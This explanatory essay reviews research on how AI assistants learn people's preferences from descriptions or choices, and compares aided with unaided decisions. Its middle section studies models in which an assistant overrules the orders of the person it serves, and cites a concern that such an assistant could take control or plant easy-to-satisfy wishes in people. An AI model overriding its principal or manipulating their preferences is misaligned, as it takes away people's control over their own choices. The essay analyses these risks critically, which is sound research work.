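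Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, also collected both words and choices. They asked 26 people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six parts, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and how far hearts travel. In one comparison, one option gained 0.7 more years of life per donor than the other and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities.

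An adaptive procedure chose about 40 comparisons per person and fitted a linear utility function with one weight for each part. People could also explain their answers in writing. Each person then answered ten new random comparisons, and the weights matched 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding comparisons people had called too close to decide.

For the 13 people who wrote explanations, Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could use that text to do better:

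| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| The fitted weights | 82.3% |
| Earlier answers and explanations, read by a language model | 64.6–73.1% |
| The same, with the fitted weights as a guide | 72.3–79.2% |

The ranges cover three language models. None beat the weights, but the best was behind by only four of the 130 test answers, which came from just 13 people. No model saw the answers without the explanations, so these results can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. The explanations may have had little to add after 40 well-chosen comparisons.

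The weights also define a score that a computer can maximise, which a written explanation doesn't. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights across people (0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance) and used the averages to design an allocation policy. In a simulation based on 2019 records, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The same weights defined utility, so the simulation tests the policy's design and not whether the weights were right.

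### Rules are easier to state than trade-offs

Words did better in an earlier experiment about shopping. In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) asked 143 students in Hong Kong to write an email telling a friend which mobile phone to buy for them. Two judges turned each email into rules. The students also looked through 32 phones and marked the ones they would consider, and the researchers fitted several standard models to those decisions. In later tests, including one three weeks afterwards, the rules from the emails were about as good as the models at predicting which phones the students would consider. They were better than rules that students entered one at a time in a form.

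A second study, about cars, allowed over 4.5 million combinations of features. Participants could win a $40,000 car that fitted their answers, with any difference in cash. This time the emails predicted better than a standard model fitted to people's decisions about individual cars.

A short description can rule out most of the options. One student wanted a black or silver phone from Sony Ericsson or Nokia, with a camera of at least 2 megapixels. Those three conditions leave 512 of the 4,096 phones that were possible in the study. An assistant would need to watch the student make many choices to rule out a pink Motorola as confidently.

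The judges didn't try to code how much one feature mattered compared with another, so the emails succeeded through cut-offs and rankings within a feature, such as Nokia before Motorola. Rules like these are of little use for lotteries. Once the obviously worse options are gone, the agent's choice depends on how much money the person would give up for a better chance of winning, and few people can put a number on that. Similarly, a tenant can simply say "no basements" but would find it easier to show the value of a minute's commute by choosing between homes.

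Stated rules can be too strict, though. Ding and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often chose products with features they had called unacceptable. Their own main tests covered which phones and cars people would consider but not the final choice, where trade-offs matter more.

### Do people know which method suits them?

Before people made the new choices, Ellis and Huang asked them whether an agent should act for them using their earlier choices or their prompt, and 61% picked their choices. About 64% picked an agent that predicted them at least as well as the other one did. Nearly half of those who picked their prompt would have been predicted better from their choices. With 13 questions, which agent predicts better depends partly on luck, so even someone with perfect insight would sometimes have picked the worse one.

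Most people were trying to pick the better agent, as 82% chose one that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. People who sent their prompts expected on average that the prompts would do better, but the prompts did worse. They had also written less informative prompts than people who sent their choices. People who sent their choices were right on average about which agent was better, but they greatly overestimated the difference. When explaining their decision, 76% of people mentioned what the AI could do and only 49% mentioned how well they themselves could communicate.

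People may also become too confident in an agent they have helped to build. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK worked on agents that would represent them on questions about home energy. GPT-5 drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview planned for an hour, the person corrected the draft, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and added detail where the two differed. Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

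When Fell put new scenarios to the people and their agents separately, some agents took the same side as their person every time and others almost never did. The agents gave strong opinions more often than the people did, and never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. In one scenario, electric cars would charge more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid.

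Participants couldn't see this pattern in their own interviews, where they had mostly watched their agent improve until it agreed with them. Some also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which explains part of the agreement. But Fell had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help, so the study can't show that taking part caused the trust. The topic was also unfamiliar, and people's answers might have changed between the interview and the survey even without an agent.

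### When words should win

Choices should convey preferences best when the next decision resembles the last ones, as it did in the lottery experiment. If a tenant gets a dog, the assistant can't infer from their previous flats how much they now want a garden, but the tenant could tell it in one sentence. Fell's participants volunteered this kind of information. One said "I would rather be cold and have beautiful windows", and another had a health condition that would make it risky to turn the heating down. An assistant that saw only which energy tariffs they chose would be unlikely to infer either.

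Describing should also work better than choosing when people know that they act against their own wishes. Someone who takes a taxi every morning but wishes they cycled can tell the assistant to stop booking taxis, whereas an agent trained on their bookings will keep ordering them. Feeds that learn from clicks can similarly miss what people want on reflection. Ellis and Huang point out that lotteries avoid both present bias (the pull of immediate rewards) and the desire to look good to others. They say that when either affects a choice, it is unclear which preference is the true one, and therefore which one an agent should be scored against.

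None of these experiments compared describing with choosing in such cases. What people write about themselves also has its own bias, since someone who describes themselves as a cyclist may be describing the person they would like to be. One of Fell's participants, on reading a draft description that called them environmentally responsible, replied that "whether I really am is another matter".

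## Why might an assistant choose better than the person it learned from?

An assistant that learns from a tenant's choices can choose better than the tenant if the tenant's mistakes are random. Random mistakes follow no pattern, but the weight *w* influences every choice in the same direction. With enough choices, the assistant can work out *w* and apply it to new flats without repeating the mistakes.

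A tenant with *w* = 2 and β = 1 would pay £200 a month to live ten minutes closer to work. Flat A is £100 a month cheaper than flat B but ten minutes further away. B is better by one unit of utility, or £100 a month, but under the noisy choice model the tenant takes A 27% of the time. An assistant that has the correct *w* takes B every time. This gains the tenant an average of 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 units per choice, or £27 a month, even though the assistant has no information about the tenant's wishes that the tenant lacks.

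### Obeying and overruling

Six years before the study of Twitter's feed, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They write of robots, but mean any autonomous system. The person knows their own weights and the assistant doesn't, and both want the person to get the option with the highest utility. Each round goes as follows:

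1. The person and the assistant see a set of options and their features.
2. The person orders one of them, with occasional mistakes as in the noisy choice model.
3. The assistant uses this order and all earlier ones to estimate the weights.
4. The assistant carries out the order or picks something else.

The order is what the person would have chosen unaided. Milli and colleagues define the "autonomy advantage" as

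Δ = expected value of (utility of the assistant's pick − utility of the order)

which is the assistant's advantage under another name. The difference is zero whenever the assistant obeys, so it can gain only by sometimes disobeying.

An earlier model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), based an assistant's reason to defer on its uncertainty about what the person wants and on the assumption that the person is good at choosing what they want. Milli and colleagues let the assistant reduce that uncertainty by learning from the person's orders, and ask how much it should still defer.

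In their first theorem, they prove that the ideal assistant never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The ideal assistant picks the option with the highest expected utility, given everything it has seen. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects to gain. Utility in the model is a weighted sum of features, so the assistant can find the best option by using its average estimate of each weight.

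Suppose again that *w* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and that the tenant chooses between A and B on two occasions. The assistant should pick B whenever its average estimate of *w* is above 1. If the tenant first orders B, the average rises from 1.25 to 1.49, and if the tenant first orders A, it falls to 0.95. The assistant obeys either way, so its first choice is no better than the tenant's. But if the tenant orders B and then A, the average after both orders is 1.18, so the assistant overrules the second order and picks B.

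| | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ordering B, then A | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Change in utility from overruling | −0.5 | +1 |
| Average effect on the second choice | −0.12 | +0.20 |

Averaged over the two kinds of tenant, the assistant gains 0.04 units, or £4 a month. But a tenant with *w* = 0.5 is £12 a month worse off on average than if the assistant had obeyed. The theorem guarantees a gain only on average across the people the assistant might be serving, weighted by how likely it initially thought each of them was, and it assumes that those starting probabilities were right.

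As the assistant sees more orders, the harm to the second kind of tenant disappears. Milli and colleagues prove that if the assistant's estimate converges on the true weights, its advantage converges on its maximum, which is the value the person loses through mistakes. At that point, the assistant carries out only optimal orders. For the tenant with *w* = 2, it obeys 73% of the time. They also prove that always obeying is ideal only if the person is fully rational.

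An assistant can gain more by choosing for a noisier person, but it needs to see more choices to learn what that person wants. If β were 5, the tenant with *w* = 2 would take the worse flat 45% of the time, and an assistant that knew *w* would gain 0.45 units per choice. But it would learn much less from each choice. Starting from even odds, an assistant typically needs about 11 choices to become 95% sure that *w* is 2 if β is 1, and about 260 if β is 5. People may well choose that many lunches or news articles, but few choose that many flats.

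Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In each round, the person chose among ten options with ten features each, and the program drew the features and the person's weights at random. The assistant's advantage grew towards the maximum while its obedience fell. When the person was more irrational, the advantage grew more slowly but ended up higher.

### When the model leaves something out

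All of this assumes that the assistant has the right list of features. Suppose the tenant also hates noise, and would pay £300 a month to avoid living above a nightclub. The assistant correctly learned from flats on quiet streets that *w* is 2, but its model has no feature for noise. If flat B is above a nightclub, A is better by 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 units, and the tenant orders it 88% of the time. The assistant overrules all of those orders, which loses the tenant an average of 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 units per choice. One such choice cancels the gain from six ordinary ones. If more than about 13% of the tenant's choices involve a nightclub, the tenant would be better off with an assistant that always obeyed.

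In the simulations, assistants with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but their advantage was still positive and rose to the maximum. For example, an assistant that tracks the colour of the front door will eventually learn that the tenant doesn't care about it. Until then, the extra feature gives it one more way to explain a surprising order, which makes it more likely to obey. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far safer than having too few.

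An assistant can sometimes detect that its model is missing a feature, because the person gives orders that the model can't explain. For example, no value of *w* makes C the best of the three flats at the start. An assistant with that formula would refuse an order for C, even if it were the first order it received. But the tenant may want C for its balcony, which the formula leaves out.

Milli and colleagues built a test for whether an assistant is missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each order, it finds the weights that make that order most probable, ignoring the other orders, and works out which option it would have picked with those weights. If it has the right features, its pick should nearly always match the order, because some set of weights will usually make the ordered option the best. If the picks often differ from the orders, the assistant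 is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, assistants with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test needs enough options. With only A and B, either order fits some value of *w*, so the test would not detect the nightclub.

The same method of estimating weights, maximum likelihood, also protects against a wrong value for β. An assistant that thinks the person is twice as noisy as they are will estimate weights twice as large, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The assistant that is ideal when the model is correct lacks this protection because its starting beliefs about the weights interfere with the rescaling. Maximum likelihood also loses this protection if one weight is fixed in advance, as the weight on rent is in the flat formula.

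The model also has no feature for being overruled, because utility depends only on the option, not on who picked it. Each time the assistant correctly replaces A with B, the tenant gains £100 a month. But a tenant who would give up more than £100 a month to have their decision respected is better off with A.

The case for disobedience has what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "darker side", because an assistant that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. It might do this only to make the person better at getting what they already want. But if it assigns even a small probability to planted wishes counting as genuine, it may expect to do better by planting wishes that are easy to satisfy, for instance by persuading the tenant to love whatever flats are plentiful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet include a term for mental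 integrity or self-determination.

### When mistakes follow a pattern

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on language models and chess, reaches a similar result without estimating anyone's utility function. It proves that a program that imitates people by making each move as often as they do cannot, on average, beat the best of them, but a program that always makes their most common move can. Similarly, an assistant that took flat B 73% of the time and flat A 27% of the time would match the tenant's average result. If it always took B, the flat the tenant takes more often, it would gain the full 0.27.

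Zhang and colleagues trained chess programs on games by human players rated below a set cap. Programs trained on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500 when they always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions where weak players often blunder, though not all in the same way. A program trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less variety in the data.

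*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of improvement requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. If most players blunder in the same way, choosing the most common move repeats the blunder.

A single person's errors can be correlated too. Suppose flat B has a service charge of £200 a month that the tenant with *w* = 2 overlooks. With the charge included, A is better by one unit, but the tenant still takes B 73% of the time, for an average loss of 0.73. An assistant that also overlooks the charge, and always does what the tenant usually does, loses one unit every time. Removing the noise now leaves the tenant worse off by an average of 0.27, the same amount it gained them before. Reading the listing carefully doesn't help if the assistant assumes that the tenant read it carefully too. It will then overestimate *w*, as it did for the tenant with the old timetable, and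 keep choosing B.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm this kind of error can do. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, because there is no independent record of real people's true preferences. When the program assumed that biased people's mistakes were random, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it had the strength of the bias slightly wrong.

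A person's mistakes can even help the program learn their preferences, if the program models them correctly. A perfectly rational tenant always takes B whether *w* is 1.1 or 5, so an assistant can't infer from that choice which value is right. A tenant with β = 1 takes B 52% of the time if *w* is 1.1 and 98% of the time if it is 5, so their choices reveal how much the commute matters to them. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small artificial environments. With enough data, seven of them had at least one setting at which the program learned more from the irrational person than from a rational one. But the program was given each simulated person's exact bias, which an assistant for real people has to find out.

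### Models of expert judges

Psychologists had tried replacing people with models of themselves long before this. In judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and then uses the formula instead of the expert. (Statisticians use the word "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

In the classic study, *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) argued that boredom, fatigue and distractions lead an expert to judge the same case differently on different occasions, and that this variation can only make the expert less accurate. A formula avoids this variation because it always gives the same case the same score.

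Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to check the results, not to choose the weights.

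The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The typical model's correlation was 0.31, and 86% of the models beat the psychologist they were built from. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, so that no patient was used for both, 72% still beat their psychologist.

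A formula also throws away whatever the expert knows that the formula can't express. Goldberg's equation for the net gain includes both effects:

gain = *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnosis and in the ratings, so it measures insight that the formula lacks. For the typical psychologist, the formula gained 0.072 from consistency and lost 0.046 from the missing insight, for a net gain of about 0.03.

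The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, which was better than a model of one psychologist achieved. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random variation.

The usual explanation was that a model of an expert captures the expert's sound policy without the expert's lapses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing models of judges with formulas whose weights he and a colleague, Corrigan, had picked at random, except that each weight had the right sign. Higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

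| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

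Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every study. Most of the gain therefore came from adding up the information consistently rather than from the particular weights the judges used.

Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did. This suggests that an assistant could split the work the same way, with the person saying what matters and the software combining it. Splitting it this way would also reduce the chance of overlooking a feature.

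Whether a model of a person's judgments predicts better than the person can depend on the form of its formula. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than the models of their own judgments. Some of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

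A later review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), combined results from 259 task settings and found an average correlation with the actual outcomes of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that raises the chance of ranking two random cases correctly from about 69% to 72%. The gain was larger when judges were less consistent, and smaller when they used information that their models lacked. Many of the settings came from laboratory studies that didn't report *C*. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases, which may overstate the models' advantage.

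Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn. They found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks, with the models ahead in 42. The gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23 and experts seemed to benefit more than novices. It is therefore fairly clear that the models help, but uncertain how much they help and who benefits most.

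### Why tastes are different

In all of these studies, the outcome did not depend on what the judge thought, as with a patient's diagnosis or a firm's bankruptcy. A tenant's preference for B over A cannot be checked against an independent outcome like these. Kaufmann and Wittmann report a gain of 0.03 for four tasks with "subjective" criteria, but those criteria were other standards of judgement, such as a physician's opinion, not the judge's own taste. With only four tasks, the result is also compatible with a sizeable loss.

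Weights also matter more for tastes than for predicting an outcome. Equal weights predict students' grades well because every judge is trying to predict the same grades. But if an assistant gave rent and commute equal weight for every tenant, it would recommend the same flat to someone who loves reading on trains and someone who can't bear trains.

Dawes points out that *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are unrelated, so the choice of weights often makes little difference. But flats close to the centre usually cost more, so cheapness and closeness are negatively correlated. If that correlation were −0.8, a formula that gave cheapness double weight and one that gave closeness double weight would be uncorrelated. Getting the weights right therefore matters more when an assistant learns them from a tenant than it did when Goldberg learned them from a psychologist.

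The most serious difference is that an assistant can't measure *C*. Goldberg could measure how much insight his formulas left out by checking whether the unexplained part of a psychologist's ratings helped to predict the diagnosis. Tastes have no diagnosis to check against, so an assistant can't measure how many of the tenant's unexplained choices are slips and how many are responses to something the formula omits, such as damp in the photographs.

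## Do assistants beat unaided choosers in direct comparisons?

Even without a diagnosis to check against, researchers can let people choose again from a short list. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) ran such a test in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, with 781 people who do small paid tasks on Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies.

### Blind choices between tasks

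Each worker first wrote a paragraph telling a friend which Prolific tasks to pick for them and which to avoid. They then ranked 50 tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes. Workers could earn a bonus if their paragraph accurately described their tastes, as judged by the ranking. Finally, each worker applied for one task. If several workers applied for the same task, a random draw decided who got it and the others got nothing.

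The workers did not finish the ranking. The tasks started in random order, and putting 50 shuffled items fully in order typically takes at least about 39 moves. The average worker's final list was only 19 moves away from the shuffled one. Most workers moved their favourites to the top and left much of the middle where it was. MBA students did the same, though to a lesser extent, when they ranked 31 company projects that would occupy them for a semester. An assistant that can complete the whole ranking therefore seems able to help a lot.

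Rusak and colleagues had a language model turn each description into utilities with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The worker's top-ranked task got a utility of 1, and the task the model judged to be the worst fit for the description got 0. For each task in between, the model estimated which gamble between those two the worker would find as good as that task.

The researchers then simulated markets in which 50 workers competed for 50 tasks, with one task each. In crowded markets, the workers had similar rankings and wanted the same tasks. In uncrowded markets, their rankings differed as much as possible. Each worker could receive a task in three ways:

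- Single application: the worker gets the task they applied for, if they win any draw for it.
- Own ranking: workers take turns in random order, and each gets the highest task on their own list that is still free.
- The model's utilities: every worker has the same budget of play money, which a program spends on chances of getting particular tasks. Popular tasks cost more.

Two days later, 704 of the workers came back. They saw the tasks the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had assigned which task, and picked the one they liked best.

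| Source of the task | Share of picks, uncrowded markets | Share of picks, crowded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Single application | about 45% | about 30% |
| Own ranking | about 35% | more than 35% (the largest share) |
| The model's utilities | about 20% | less than 35% |

In uncrowded markets, workers preferred the task they had chosen for themselves to the model's by about two to one. The model did much better in crowded markets, but workers' own rankings still came first. Rusak and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people prefer the model's matches to "simpler alternatives" when competition is high. That can be true only in comparison with the single application, and even there, lost draws may explain part of the change. An application that lost its draw produced no task, so a few workers had only two tasks to choose from, and lost draws are more common in crowded markets.

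### The allocation method changed too

The comparison between the model's utilities and workers' own rankings has a more basic problem, because each was always paired with a different method of assigning tasks. Suppose two workers both like a puzzle task best (utility 1) and a map task second. The first likes the map almost as much (0.9), but the second likes it much less (0.2). Their rankings are identical despite this difference. If they choose in random order, their total utility is 1.9 when the second worker goes first and 1.2 when the first does, an average of 1.55. A method that uses how strong their preferences are can give the second worker the puzzle every time, for a total of 1.9.

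The play-money method can therefore do better in crowded markets even if the model captures workers' preferences no better than their own rankings do. It can also do worse for reasons unrelated to the model. In the uncrowded simulations, taking turns gave most workers the first task on their list, and the play-money method did slightly worse, whether judged by the workers' rankings or by the model's utilities. This result doesn't prove that the model got workers' preferences wrong. To test this, the researchers could have run the turn-taking method twice, once with workers' own rankings and once with the rankings implied by the model's utilities.

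The researchers also told the model each worker's favourite task, in addition to giving it the description. The test mostly covered the part of the list that workers had sorted carefully. When the researchers simulated taking turns in random groups of 50, more than 90% of workers got a task from their own top 15. The model should help most with tasks in the middle of the list, which workers had barely looked at, but few workers had to choose between those.

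Some indirect evidence bears on the middle of the list. The model's ordering was much closer to workers' rankings than chance would predict, and closer still for workers who had made more moves (the correlation between moves and disagreement was −0.38). Rusak and colleagues infer that the comparison with rankings understates the model's performance, because some of the disagreement comes from careless ranking. That is plausible, but people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions.

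A later experiment by the same three researchers varied the length of the list. According to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. Their effort levelled off as the list grew, and their choices became less stable. A language model working from their descriptions handled long lists better, because rating one more option takes it almost no extra computation. If this holds up, whether the assistant chooses better than the person depends largely on how many options there are. Manning's résumé lists *Taste-as-Program*, a paper with Rusak and Horton that is probably this work, as still in progress.

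### Shopping aids

Researchers were comparing aided with unaided shoppers long before language models. Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two tools in an online shop. One screened products against what the shopper said they wanted, and the other showed selected products side by side in a table. With either tool, shoppers seriously considered fewer but better products. Häubl and Trifts concluded that such tools can help shoppers make much better decisions with substantially less effort, although the table improved only some of their measures of quality.

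Two of their measures were whether shoppers bought a dominated product and whether they wanted to switch after seeing the alternatives. Steering people away from dominated products takes almost no knowledge of their tastes, so the wish to switch is better evidence of whether a choice suited them. People's reluctance to give up what they already have should reduce switching about equally with and without the tool. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than either group's rate, unless using the tool also makes people more attached to what they picked.

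Later experiments used the same test to compare one tool with another. Pu, Chen and Kumar explain that these tools address the long time it takes to choose accurately, which requires sifting through every option and weighing its pros and cons on several features. Shopping sites usually offer a form, where a tenant might enter a maximum rent and commute and get back the closest matches. With example critiquing, the site shows a few flats, the tenant reacts ("like this one, but nearer the station"), and the site shows more.

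In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, Viappiani and colleagues compared form-filling with two versions of example critiquing in a user study. Critiquing led to almost three times the decision accuracy and took slightly more effort. Accuracy in this research usually means the share of people who still want the option they found with the tool after looking through all the options. By that measure, most people who filled in forms must have missed the option they would have liked best, because a rate that can almost triple is at most slightly over a third.

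A form is itself an aid, so we can't infer from this result how either group would have done with no tool at all. Critiquing also doesn't always do better. Other user studies found that tools based on examples reduced errors and search time only when people faced complex trade-offs, and did about as well as ranked lists on simple tasks. For example, a tenant who wants the cheapest flat within a mile of the station can just sort by price.

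### Patients and their values

Medicine has by far the most trials of help with personal choices. A patient decision aid explains the treatment or screening options, gives the chances of benefit and harm, and helps the patient work out which outcomes matter most to them. Most are leaflets, videos or websites with fixed content, not AI, and they leave the choice to the patient and doctor.

In 2024 Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated the Cochrane review of patient decision aids, which covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Its main measure is whether patients make an informed choice that fits their own values. In the 21 trials that compared aids with usual care on this measure, patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40 patients in 100 did so under usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers rated the certainty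 of this evidence as moderate.

This measure fits an assistant's purpose better than a match rate does, because it can count a patient's choice as wrong. Someone who says that avoiding side effects matters most, and then picks the treatment with the most side effects, has chosen badly by their own standard. But many trials count a choice as a success only if the patient also knows the relevant facts, and the aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100.

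A measure that counts informed choices that fit the patient's values can rise through knowledge alone. Suppose an aid raises the share of patients who know the facts from 50% to 75%, and 80% of informed patients choose in line with their values both before and after. The share who make an informed choice that fits their values rises from 40% to 60%, although informed patients are no better than before at matching treatments to what they want. Patients are still better off knowing what they have agreed to, but the result is stronger evidence that an AI assistant can help by explaining the options than that it can learn someone's values and choose for them.

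### Investors and their portfolios

Robo-advisers are programs that build or adjust an investor's portfolio. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage who had access to one. Investors who had held only a few stocks became better diversified after they adopted it, and their portfolios fluctuated less and performed better. Investors who already held many stocks traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The program also reduced some bad habits, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping shares that have fallen, but did not eliminate them.

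These investors were using their own money, unlike the participants in most of the laboratory studies. But the researchers measured the quality of the portfolios, not how well they suited their owners. That distinction matters little for an investor with three stocks, because spreading the money across more investments usually lowers the risk without lowering the expected return, and almost anyone who dislikes risk should want that.

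An adviser might score well on diversification without asking any questions, but the right amount of risk depends on the investor. A portfolio that is ideal for a 30-year-old saving for retirement would be reckless for someone who needs the money for a deposit next spring, even though both could get the same return and volatility.

### Negotiating for someone else

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. They could let an AI act for them, and the researchers also asked them how much help they wanted. Players held coloured chips, and each colour had a private value that differed from player to player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. The researchers measured the value each group gained by trading as a share of the most it could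 have gained.

Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided each turn whether to use the help. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it.

| Help available | Change in the group's score against groups without AI | Players who would choose it for another game |
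|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. Groups with access to the delegate scored about 0.62, compared with 0.537 for groups without AI. This result is uncertain because its *p*-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, with the same recruitment rules and pay, so players were not randomly assigned to have AI or not. The effect on individual players was smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

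Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed the offer they had drafted, and players kept their decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time.

Their data on individual trades fit this explanation poorly. When players used the AI to make an offer and another player accepted, the trade created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29), and there were about as many such trades. The gap was wider for offers that players made without AI (2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games), and players spoiling the AI's advice can't explain that gap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' generous trades may have encouraged others to propose bigger ones. They also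 acknowledge that good bargainers may have preferred to play without AI when the only alternative was to hand over control.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. That left less time to read and edit the adviser's suggestion, whereas players did not need to edit the delegate's proposals.

Players weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the adviser. The instructions gave no information about how well the AI played, so players could judge it only from their own games. Many who preferred the adviser said they valued control, which the score doesn't measure. Similarly, the mathematical model of obedience doesn't account for any dislike of being overruled.

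### Where the gains come from

An assistant can help a person choose by finding options, supplying facts, calculating, or knowing what the person wants. Only the last depends on preference elicitation, and most of these comparisons test it together with the others.

| Comparison | What the assistant knew about the person | What else could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific tasks | A short description and the favourite task | Patience with a long list, and a different way of sharing out tasks |
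| Shopping aids | Which features the shopper said they wanted | Faster search and easier comparison |
| Patient decision aids | Usually nothing, since patients apply their own values | Facts about treatments and risks |
| Robo-adviser | Current holdings and some preferences | Calculating a diversified portfolio |
| Negotiation | Chip values set by the experimenter | Better bargaining |

An experimenter can separate these sources by adding an assistant that has every advantage except knowledge of the individual. Suppose a tenant would pay £15 a month to shorten the journey by a minute. Searching alone, they find only flats A and C and choose A, which has a utility of −1,950. An assistant that reads every listing also finds flat B, and a flat E that costs £1,650 and is eight minutes from the office. If it assumes the tenant would pay £12 a minute, as the average person would, it picks B. The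 tenant gains 150 in utility, all from search. If the assistant asks and learns that the figure is £15, it picks E, which has a utility of −1,770, and the tenant gains another 30.

So the assistant's advantage is 180, and elicitation contributes a sixth of it. The parts also depend on each other, because knowing someone's tastes is worth more when there are more options to apply them to. If the assistant had known the tenant's weight but seen only A and C, it could have added nothing, since those two flats tie at £15 a minute.

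Bose and colleagues included such a control, a reply suited to the average user, in their study with simulated users. Rusak and colleagues' experiment lacked this control but needed it, since some tasks pay $20 an hour for easy work, and a model could guess that most workers would like them without reading any description of the worker.

The negotiation experiment comes close to isolating negotiating skill, because the experimenter set the value of every chip and nobody had to work out what they wanted. If the delegate's gain is real, it came without any preference elicitation. No study here isolates the effect of knowing the person's preferences, which would require giving the person and the assistant the same options, facts and time.

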